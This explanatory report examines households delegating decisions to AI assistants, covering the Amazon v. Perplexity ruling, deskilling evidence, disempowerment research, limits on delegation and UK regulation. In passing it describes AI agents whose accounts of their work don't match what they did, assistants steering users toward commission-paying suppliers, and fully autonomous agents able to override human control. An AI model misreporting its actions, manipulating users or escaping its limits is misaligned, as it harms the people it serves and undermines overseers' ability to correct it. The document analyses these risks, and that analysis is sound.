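A householder can authorise an assistant to use their account with a supplier, but can't waive the supplier's terms, including any ban on automated access. The leading case on this is *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for people using their own accounts. Amazon tried to block it, sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Amazon complained, among other things, that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent. On 9 March 2026, a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had.

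The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. The Comet browser runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only Comet contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. It added that ruling for Amazon could expose users to criminal liability, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

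Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court, which has not yet reached a final decision.

The ruling is narrow. It concerns one anti-hacking law and its Californian counterpart, and the judges stressed that they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents. Amazon could still try other claims, such as interference with its property or contracts. An assistant that logged in from its provider's own servers would be in a weaker position than Comet. The ruling also does not require any business to accept assistants, so an energy supplier could still close the account of a customer who had broken its terms.

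The reasoning also has a disadvantage for users. If a customer is the one who accesses the shop, with the assistant as a tool, it is easier to argue that the customer also placed the order. The court didn't decide that question, but the view of assistants that protected Perplexity would leave the householder bound by the two-year contract.

### Moving liability as autonomy rises

Some lawyers and researchers want liability to depend on how much the system does alone. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks that under English law a developer is already more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. In 2025 the think tank interface proposed a formal version based on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability away from the person in the car once the car can drive itself. Users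 would keep most of the liability for agents at the lowest two of five levels of autonomy. Liability would begin to shift to developers and integrators at the middle levels, which roughly describe an assistant that switches energy suppliers.

A provider could exploit this approach by asking for more approvals, which would reduce its liability by making the system count as less autonomous, even if people accepted the requests without reading them. A better test might be who could have prevented the loss most cheaply, which is close to the parliamentary committee's view that responsibility should fall on those best able to prevent harm. In the energy case, the provider could have built in a check that blocked any contract longer than a year until the householder agreed. The householder had already set that limit and could do little more than read the bills.

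## Whether people can take decisions back

A householder can end an assistant's mandate in a minute by removing the payment card and cancelling the tokens. They then have to choose the next energy tariff themselves or find another assistant to do it. Four things can make this harder than it was before they began delegating.

| What makes it harder | In the household | What would show it at work |
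|---|---|---|
| Skills fade without use | The householder no longer knows what a good tariff looks like | People do worse without the assistant than they did before they had it, and worse than similar people who kept practising |
| The assistant holds the memory | A rival doesn't know that everyone is at home during the day | People stay with an assistant when a better one is available, but leave once they can take its memory with them |
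| Businesses close older channels | The supplier no longer answers the phone | People who want to act for themselves wait longer or pay more than they used to, or can't do it at all |
| Other people keep delegating | Their assistants take the cheapest tariffs first | People who never delegated get worse results as others start to |

### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. Because the centres then used it only on some days, the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before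 it arrived with those from the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations performed without it. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

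This was an observational study, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the detection of advanced adenomas didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Even when using the software, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Either they had lost more skill than the software made up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

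A Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform colonoscopies after AI software is taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the software | While using it | After its removal |
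|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, but they showed no clear sign of learning from it or losing skill.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, and a doctor who expects help tomorrow may look less carefully today. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such an effect may disappear once the software is removed, in which case taking the decision back would be enough to restore the doctors' performance. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors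 performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about them.

Evidence from outside medicine is also mixed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked an AI for help more often when asking cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People who find puzzles hard may ask more often, which could explain part of the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews studies whose effects on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive. People seem to keep or gain ability when they do the thinking themselves, but this explanation is unproven because none of the studies randomly assigned how people divided the thinking with the AI.

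None of these studies tested whether households forget how to choose an energy tariff. A doctor may do hundreds of colonoscopies a year, while a household might choose a tariff once. Many householders therefore have little skill to lose, but those who have some get few chances to practise it.

### Why heavy delegators' own view can't settle it

The user survey in Anthropic's June 2026 report is more encouraging. Of the respondents, 57 per cent said AI had made their skills more valuable, and 68 per cent said they learned more with it. People who handed over more whole tasks were more likely to say their skills were gaining value, and about as likely as others to say they were learning more.

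But a skill can gain value while the person gets worse at it. A translator might earn more by checking AI translations and still become slower and clumsier at translating alone. People who never work unaided also have little chance to notice a decline. A test would be more reliable than their confidence, since the programmers whose code had hidden defects also felt sure of it. And people who benefit from delegating are probably more likely to keep doing it, so they would be overrepresented among heavy delegators.

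Anthropic accepts that its data don't rule out a loss of skill. To check for one, researchers would have to test people who delegate a lot and people who delegate little on the same task without AI, then test both groups again a year later.

### Handing over judgments

Some people let an assistant make decisions about how to live, which are harder to test than polyp detection. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or actions that depended on their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone really values or what they did next.

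Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, the three kinds together occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and below 1 per cent of those about software development.

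In one pattern, people asked an AI assistant to write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and the assistant told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. They sent the messages with few changes and came back for the next instruction. The most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first.

Some users later regretted what they had done. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations. At that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have 18,000 of this kind daily. Typical remarks, reworded to protect privacy, included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most people who had acted on false beliefs continued to believe them.

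The researchers could see regret only when someone expressed it in the same conversation, so the true rate is probably higher. They didn't follow anyone over time or test whether dependent users could manage without the assistant. The classifications are also approximate. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human rater's, but the scale had only four levels.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, but those where users showed signs of having acted against their values got one less often. People may therefore fail to take a decision back because, at the time, they are happy to have given it away. Sharma and colleagues allow that this approval could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

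### What the assistant remembers

After a few years, an assistant has a lot of information about a household. Some of this is easy to replace. The supplier can resend old bills, and the householder can tell a new assistant that they prefer a fixed price. Preferences that the old assistant inferred, such as that the householder always rejects suppliers with no phone line, are harder to pass on because the householder may never have put them into words.

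*Agentic AI and consumers* warns that people may find it difficult to move their data, preferences or an agent's "memory" out of a closed system. This could keep someone with a worse assistant. In an invented example, a rival assistant would save a householder £3 on each of 12 decisions a year, or £36, but setting it up takes time worth £30. Because it doesn't know the household, it makes a £40 mistake in 6 per cent of decisions during the first year, compared with 2 per cent for the old assistant. The extra mistakes cost £19.20, so switching costs £49.20 in total and takes about 16 months to pay for itself. If the memory could move too and prevented the extra mistakes, it would take 10 months.

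A householder who looks only one year ahead would stay with the old assistant until it cost them about £4 more per decision than the rival. The old provider could use that margin to raise its price or to favour suppliers that pay it commission.

A householder who wants to go back to making the decisions themselves needs the assistant's memory too, because they have to know which contracts they hold, when each one ends and how to log in. An export that only another assistant can read wouldn't help them.

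### When the old channels close

A phone line has fixed costs, so it becomes more expensive per customer as people stop using it. If a supplier spends £2 million a year on a line that a million customers use, it costs £2 per customer. If 900,000 of them switch to assistants, it costs £20 per remaining customer, and the supplier has good reason to close the line or charge for it. A customer's ability to go back to phoning therefore depends partly on how many other people have delegated, which they can't control.

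For now, some businesses are trying to keep assistants out. Resy threatens to delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, and Amazon went to court to block Perplexity's assistant. These companies want people to keep using the companies' own websites and apps. That could change if most orders came through assistants. The first sign would probably be worse service for people who don't use them, such as longer waits on the phone or offers that only assistants can accept.

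### Falling behind those who continue

People can also find it hard to stop delegating because others still do. Suppose a supplier offers 50,000 discounts worth £100 each, and a million households want one. If nobody uses an assistant, each household has a 5 per cent chance of getting a discount, worth £5 on average. If everyone uses an assistant that costs £3 a year, each household still has a 5 per cent chance, but its average gain falls to £2 after paying for the assistant. Anyone who gives up their assistant gets nothing, because the other assistants claim every discount first. All the households would be better off if nobody delegated, but no household gains by stopping alone.

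This applies only when people compete for something scarce. If a household's assistant cancels an unused subscription, the neighbours are no worse off, and the household can stop delegating without falling behind them.

Competition is much harder to avoid at work. A company that checks every AI decision by hand may lose customers to one that doesn't, and its staff can't decide on their own to slow down.

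### From separate decisions to whole institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this kind of pressure could cost people their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Two of the paper's authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Who's in Charge?*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

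1. Institutions serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people's work.
2. As AI replaces that work, institutions need people less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to look after its citizens, much as some governments that live on oil revenue do now.
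3. Each organisation still has good reasons to delegate, because those that refuse lose out to those that don't.
4. Lost influence in one area spreads to others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
5. People could eventually lose so much influence that they couldn't win it back, even if every AI system did the job it was given.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. A million households that let assistants choose their electricity tariffs are still spending their own money, so suppliers still have to provide something they want. People would lose much more influence if they also lost their wages. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and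 people could move on to more complex work, which AI may also be able to do.

They offer no measurements to support their argument, but they suggest signs that could be measured. These include a growing share of national income going to AI rather than to labour or capital, more unsupervised spending by AI systems, and more large corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

### Why it might not happen

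Competition between providers is one safeguard. If people can easily switch assistants, the threat of losing them should push providers to serve them well. But people who can switch may still find it hard to stop using assistants altogether, because competition among the people and companies that use them puts those who stop at a disadvantage.

Voters can also protect the choice by electing governments that, for example, could require suppliers to keep a phone line. Three US states have already passed laws on surveillance pricing. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to voters partly because they need their taxes, work and military service. If people came to depend on the state for their income instead, the state would have power over them.

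Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down, such as people noticing what is happening to them, organising and resisting. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička says that new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends current trends. However, Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that it may fail because the same pressures act on every institution at once. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance but doesn't show that it would succeed, and neither paper estimates how likely that is.

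Some earlier losses of skill are reassuring too. Few people miss washing clothes by hand, and Sharma and colleagues say that someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't lost any power over their life. They count losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it.

It also matters whether people need the lost skill to check the tool. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a £40,000 electricity bill is wrong, but a householder who no longer knows what electricity normally costs can't tell whether the assistant has chosen well, so they won't know when to take the decision back.

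### Keeping a way back

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. It is easier to make sure that a single household can take back the decisions it has delegated.

Householders should be able to download the assistant's memory in a form that both people and rival assistants can read, and to edit it before passing it on. The memory may include other people's secrets from the householder's inbox. It may also contain the old assistant's biases. If the assistant kept choosing a supplier that paid commission, it might have recorded that the household "prefers" that supplier. A portable memory makes it easier to change assistants, but it does little for people who no longer know how to make the decisions themselves.

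A phone number on a website is weak evidence that a company has a working non-AI channel. A better test is to ask ordinary customers to cancel a contract without an assistant, and record how many succeed and how long it takes. Keeping the channel open costs money, and customers who never use it will probably pay part of the cost. They still benefit from having it available in case their own assistant fails.

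**Practice without the assistant.** *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) describes guidance for software teams that recommends "manual days", when people work without AI to preserve their skills. The logic-puzzle study suggests gentler versions, such as having people try a problem before they see the AI's answer. A householder could choose one tariff a year personally and then compare it with the assistant's choice. On the earlier invented figures, this costs £4.60 more than delegating the decision, but it gives the householder some idea of how good the assistant is. Nobody knows how much practice is enough, and once a year may be too little.

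An end date on a mandate makes the householder decide again, but its effect depends mostly on what happens if they do nothing. If the mandate renews automatically, the date makes very little difference. If everything stops, the electricity bill may go unpaid. A safer arrangement would let the assistant keep paying existing bills but stop it signing new contracts. The renewal notice should arrive before any contract ends, and show what the assistant did during the year and what it cost. Even then, people who approve almost every request will probably renew almost every mandate, especially if they can no longer do the work themselves.

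A household could test all of this by switching the assistant off for two weeks each year, at a time when no contract is due to end. If the householder can't find the account details, reach the supplier or understand the bill, they can switch the assistant back on and fix the problem before they need to stop using it permanently.

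## Which decisions should stay with people

There may be decisions that people should never hand over, even if they could easily take them back. The law already prohibits people from delegating a few decisions to other people.

### Legal limits on human delegates

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs how relatives, carers and courts decide for people who can't make a particular decision themselves, for example because of dementia. Under section 27, nobody can use the Act to consent on another person's behalf to marriage, a civil partnership, sexual relations or the adoption of that person's child. Section 29 applies the same rule to voting in elections and referendums. These limits apply even to an attorney the person chose while they were well.

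The official *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* gives two reasons for excluding these decisions. Some are "so personal to the individual concerned", and other legislation governs the rest. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give adoption as an example of the second kind. Adoption law has its own rules for proceeding without the consent of a birth parent who can't give it, so the parent doesn't necessarily keep the decision. Section 28 similarly leaves some psychiatric treatment to the Mental Health Act. Northern Ireland's equivalent law has no such exclusion, because it was designed to replace the separate mental health legislation for people aged 16 and over. But it does exclude marriage and voting, and the official notes on *Sections 285 and 286* explain that many of the excluded decisions are too personal for anyone else to make.

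A decision's seriousness doesn't determine whether it is on the list. Other people can decide that someone who lacks capacity should move into a care home or have major surgery, which can kill, but they can't consent to a marriage for that person, even though a marriage can end in divorce.

The person also keeps the vote. The Electoral Administration Act 2006 abolished the common-law rule that someone's mental state could make them legally incapable of voting. Someone with severe dementia may therefore vote, but if they don't, the vote goes unused. Cardiff University's *Mental incapacity is not a legal incapacity to vote* explains that Lord Rix proposed the change because he saw shutting disabled people out of elections as a bigger threat than a few uninformed votes.

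The Act covers people who may be unable to supervise a delegate or change their minds. A householder with an AI assistant can usually do both, so the Act doesn't settle what they may delegate. A British voter can even appoint a proxy to cast their vote. The voter is supposed to choose the candidate, but the ballot is secret, so no one can check that the proxy followed their instructions.

### Grave and permanent errors

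People often want to keep a decision because a mistake would be terrible and nobody could undo it. But the severity of a mistake matters whoever makes it. The extra harm expected from delegating is:

*(assistant's error rate − person's error rate) × harm from an error*

If an assistant makes fewer errors than people do, the case for delegating to it grows stronger as errors become more harmful. In an invented example, patients choose the wrong treatment 3 per cent of the time and an assistant does so 1 per cent of the time. If the wrong treatment shortens a patient's life by one year, delegating saves an average of 0.02 years of life per patient, and if it shortens life by ten years, delegating saves 0.2.

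Supporters of handing more decisions to AI apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

The worse a mistake would be, the more evidence people need before they delegate a decision. If an assistant makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, so it takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. A fleet of cars can complete that many journeys quickly, but a hospital might face a particular end-of-life decision only ten times a year, and doctors and families may never agree on which choices were mistakes.

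The argument from severity is strongest for medical consent, because many treatments can't be reversed. Even there, the right choice can depend on what the patient values. A singer might refuse an operation that could damage their voice, and a record of successful operations wouldn't show that the singer was wrong.

The argument that a mistake could do serious, permanent harm is weaker for dismissals, apologies and votes. A tribunal can order an employer to take back or compensate someone it dismissed unfairly, and a person can usually follow a clumsy apology with a better one. Nobody can recast a vote, but a single vote rarely changes a result. Delegating votes would be dangerous if a model with a slight political bias chose for five million people.

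### Someone who can answer for the decision

An employer is legally responsible for a dismissal whether a manager or an assistant picked the employee, so the law can hold someone to account without requiring a person to make the choice. In Britain, an employer defending an unfair dismissal claim has to show its reason for the dismissal, and the tribunal considers whether the employer acted reasonably. The employer may struggle to explain the dismissal if the manager accepted the assistant's recommendation within seconds and can only guess at the reason.

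American courts face a similar problem when they review government agencies that know more about their subjects than judges do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) explains that the courts check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, rather than plausible ones made up afterwards. This standard is hard for AI to meet because AI agents' descriptions of their work don't always match what they did. A manager who has to answer for a dismissal should therefore examine the evidence before agreeing to it.

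Pope Leo XIV's remarks on 30 October 2026 also focused mainly on responsibility. He called for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force, according to *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). He urged governments meeting in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In an address to AI scientists the same day, he warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

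The Pope asked for oversight, which doesn't always require a person to make each decision. "Informed" is still a high standard, and many of the approvals people give assistants wouldn't meet it. The range of decisions is also very wide. A car's automatic brakes affect human life, but nobody could approve each use in time, so overseeing them has to mean testing them and being able to withdraw them from use. A commander usually has time to decide whether to attack, so the case for requiring a human decision is much stronger.

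Voters don't have to justify their votes to anyone, and the secret ballot exists partly to protect them from being made to. Patients don't have to give a good reason for their decisions either. Under the Mental Capacity Act, making an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that a person is unable to decide. The doctor is responsible for the advice and the treatment. Someone who owes an apology remains responsible for what they did, whoever writes the apology.

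### When choosing is part of the value

Suppose someone forgets their brother's birthday, and their AI assistant finds his angry message and sends a graceful apology before they have read it. The brother has received the right words, but the person who forgot hasn't admitted doing anything wrong. A better model wouldn't fix this, because it can't make that admission for them.

People can delegate the drafting and sending of an apology, but they have to recognise the wrong themselves. A householder who knows they behaved badly and asks for help with the wording has still apologised.

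Voting should also stay with people. An assistant might predict its user's vote correctly 99 per cent of the time. If everyone let such an assistant vote for them, the same candidate would usually win, but the election would record AI predictions of what people wanted. People would also have less reason to read the leaflets that might have changed their minds.

A ban on delegated voting can protect only a voter's formal authority over the vote. Polling staff can make sure that voters mark the paper in person, but not that they chose the name themselves. Someone who asks an assistant for a name and copies it down has given up real authority over the vote.

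Many patients want to decide what happens to their own bodies. Others would rather leave the decision to a doctor they trust, and forcing a frightened patient to choose may not respect them. When a manager dismisses an employee, making the choice has no special value for the manager, but the employee may want a person to have considered their case. Caputo notes that researchers have found "dignitary harms" in some automated decisions. A manager who only delivers the assistant's decision in person doesn't avoid that harm.

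### Decisions that control the delegation

An assistant that has a £50 spending limit and permission to raise it has no effective limit. The householder therefore needs to keep deciding what the assistant may spend, which alerts it can switch off and whether it stays authorised to act. Even an excellent assistant needs these controls, because they let the householder find out if its performance declines and step in.

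Caputo suggests that governments might treat some larger decisions the same way, including decisions about the thresholds at which AI risks become critical and about the military's use of autonomous AI. AI systems could do much of the technical research for a threshold, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result. US law offers a model for limited delegation. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance.

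Voting fits this argument well, because voters choose the people who make laws about AI. Medical consent usually doesn't fit, although choosing who may consent for you in future does. Firing an employee fits only in unusual cases, such as when the employee's job is to audit the assistant. Apologizing doesn't fit at all.

The argument also has a practical weakness, because a householder who accepts whatever spending limit the assistant suggests keeps very little real authority. People who find the settings confusing may need help from someone other than the assistant's provider.

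*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) opposes agents that could escape this kind of control. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between set paths; at the third, it picks tools; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond the limits its developers set, which could let it override human control.

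"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed", a 2025 paper, examines products, industry surveys and earlier research in terms of 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. It concludes that risks to people grow as agents become more autonomous, and finds no clear benefit from full autonomy. It doesn't object to delegation in general, and considers partly autonomous agents a better balance of risk and benefit. But it doesn't measure how often each kind of agent causes harm.

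A boundary based on whether an agent writes and runs code is hard to apply. Many coding agents now work inside environments that limit what their code can reach. An agent that writes no code but has an unlimited payment card could do a household more damage than a coding agent restricted in this way. It would be more useful to ask whether an agent can get past its limits than whether it writes code.

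Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm from 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and realised the mistake. This is a good argument for human checks, but those people had a second source of information, which a householder who sees only the assistant's own report lacks.

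Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could compensate for human error and irrationality, or that highly capable AI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over AI that capable. They don't say how much benefit people should give up to keep that control, so their argument is less convincing where human involvement causes deaths.

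### Delegating a task and delegating government

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will do so, and in many cases should, provided it is safe. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and had described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

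Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He objected that Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused rivals of talking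 about human control without changing what they build.

The executives state similar principles, and their companies all sell AI that does more and more work on its own. They are also competitors with a commercial interest in how the public sees them. Amodei's distinction is useful whatever one thinks of the quarrel, but it needs a clearer boundary.

Someone who delegates a task sets the goal, can judge the result and can take the task back. Governing is different because it means deciding what to do when people want different things, and holding those who disagree to the decision. A householder can let an assistant choose their own electricity tariff, but not how much electricity the neighbours may use. The software might make both decisions well, but the householder can't delegate the second one because the neighbours haven't consented to it.

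By this standard, driving a car is a task, but distributing a country's resources is government. It would still be government if the AI based its choices on human values, as Amodei suggested it might, because people disagree about which values should come first.

Some life-critical decisions could be either tasks or acts of governing, depending on who sets the priorities. Suppose two people need the only available ambulance. An AI system that applies priorities set by a public authority is carrying out a task, but one that sets the priorities itself is governing. Elected governments already delegate this kind of power to agencies, within limits and subject to court review. They could reasonably delegate some of it to AI if voters could still change the rules and take the power back. Mills summarises the case for a handover as the claim that refusal becomes irrational once AI is demonstrably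 better. But for priorities like these, people would first have to agree on what counts as better.

Letting AI assistants carry out tasks but not govern wouldn't prevent every loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could also lose influence gradually, through many separate acts of delegation.

### Bans, paternalism and disability

Banning people from delegating their own decisions is paternalistic, and the burden would fall most heavily on disabled people who use an assistant to live more independently. Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention an agent that helps a blind person use busy staircases. An assistant could also read that person a consent form. Without the assistant, they might have to share private medical information with a relative or care worker.

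The Mental Capacity Act requires people to take all practicable steps to help someone decide before treating them as unable to. In one example from the Act's Code of Practice, a man arrives at hospital after a road accident, unable to speak. Staff assume he can't make decisions until a nurse recognises that he is using sign language. With an interpreter, he can decide about further treatment himself. An AI assistant could sometimes provide similar help.

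The United Nations committee on disability rights goes further. It has called for an end to every arrangement in which one person decides for another, and for people to get support with making their own decisions instead. Harding (2021) notes in *He got down on one Knee* that this view has been particularly controversial.

A rule that reserves a decision for people should therefore restrict who makes the choice, but let an assistant read documents aloud, explain options, fill in forms and communicate the answer. The boundary will sometimes be unclear, since an assistant that explains four treatments may also steer the patient towards one. The Code warns human supporters against excessive persuasion. The same standard should apply to assistants, especially as most readers in the e-book experiment did not notice how a chatbot had influenced them.

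Limits on delegation are harder to call paternalistic when the decision affects other people. A ban on delegated voting protects the whole electorate, and a rule requiring a manager to consider a dismissal protects the employee. A ban on delegating one's own medical consent, however, mainly restricts the patient. Hospitals could ask patients to decide for themselves by default, but let them choose in advance to rely on another person or an AI assistant. Delegated apologies should not be regulated by law, since the person who receives one can object to it directly.

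### A fixed list or a test

Lawmakers could reserve decisions for people by listing them or by setting a test. *The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026), a contribution to a European Commission discussion site, proposes both. The test is based on whether someone can undo the action, how large its effects are, whether it expresses something essential about the user, and whether a person has time to review it. The list, which Valente calls the "non-delegable core", would apply whatever the user wanted. It includes irreversible medical decisions, starting or ending important relationships, and binding contracts.

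| Decision | Fixed list | Test of stakes, reversibility and personal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Reserves it for everyone | Might allow it for someone who cares little about politics, because one vote rarely changes the result |
| Raising the assistant's spending limit from £50 to £100 | Reserves it if the list covers the assistant's own limits | Might allow it, because the sum is small and the householder can lower the limit again |
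| Signing an energy contract | Valente's list reserves it | Allows it if leaving is cheap |
| Selling a grandmother's clock for £40 | Probably misses it | Reserves it, but only if the assistant knows what the clock means to the family |

Valente's list is too broad for household use. Almost every online purchase is a binding contract, so the householder would have to authorise each one. That would bring back approval fatigue, which Valente also warns about.

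A test handles contracts better than a list because it can treat a cancellable tariff differently from a two-year commitment. However, the assistant will often apply the test itself, and it may be overconfident. A bank can enforce a listed rule more reliably, for example by requiring the householder to log in personally before anyone raises the spending limit.

The test is weakest for votes and changes to the assistant's own limits, because each vote or change looks minor on its own. A short list should cover those, and the test can handle most other decisions. Neither will identify everything that matters to a particular family. Valente would let users add their own items to the list, so the householder could tell the assistant never to sell the clock.

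## What regulators ask of providers, and what they should ask

People will delegate most of what a household wants from an assistant, except the few things as personal as a vote or an apology. Regulators have to judge whether providers handle these tasks properly, and in Britain several regulators share that work. For the household-bills assistant, the CMA checks whether the provider treats its user fairly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers the assistant's use of the inbox, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) payments and financial advice, and Ofcom the broadband contract. These four cooperate through the DRCF. Ofgem, the energy regulator, isn't a member, even though energy is often one of a household's largest bills.

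### What UK regulators asked for in 2026

On 9 March, the CMA published *Agentic AI and consumers* alongside guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Its main message was that consumer law applies equally whether a business deals with customers through people or AI. *When AI Acts* (Chan, 2026) explains that a business is responsible for its agent even if another company designed it. A breach can lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover and an order to compensate customers.

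The guidance is most specific about monitoring. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent keeps leaving out the shop's extended returns policy, the business should quickly correct its prompts and workflows.

In that example, a shop uses an agent to deal with its customers, whereas the household's assistant deals with shops on a customer's behalf. The law still applies to the assistant's provider, because the householder is the provider's customer. The CMA considers it likely to be unlawful for an agent to steer, pressure or mislead people in ways that harm their economic interests. But a reviewer can check the shop agent's answers against a written refund policy. To check whether the household's assistant chose the right tariff, a reviewer would need to know what the household wanted.

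The ICO published a report on agentic AI within weeks of the CMA's guidance. According to Chan, the ICO warned that providers may define their purposes for using personal data too broadly, because agents take on open-ended tasks. Almost anything in an inbox could be relevant to a task like "keep the bills low." It also worried about how much personal information one assistant would accumulate. Neither regulator proposed new legislation.

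The four regulators' joint statement of 30 October described the work each was doing, how they would collaborate, and how existing law applies to personal AI agents. According to DRCF (2026), they wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers on 16 November to set out what they expected of firms bringing these products to market. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* reports that firms must meet their legal obligations before launch.

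In the letter, the regulators also complained that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore criticises ministers too, because no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services for people. If the household's assistant wrongly claimed a council tax discount, the householder would have to deal with the council, and consumer law would be of little help.

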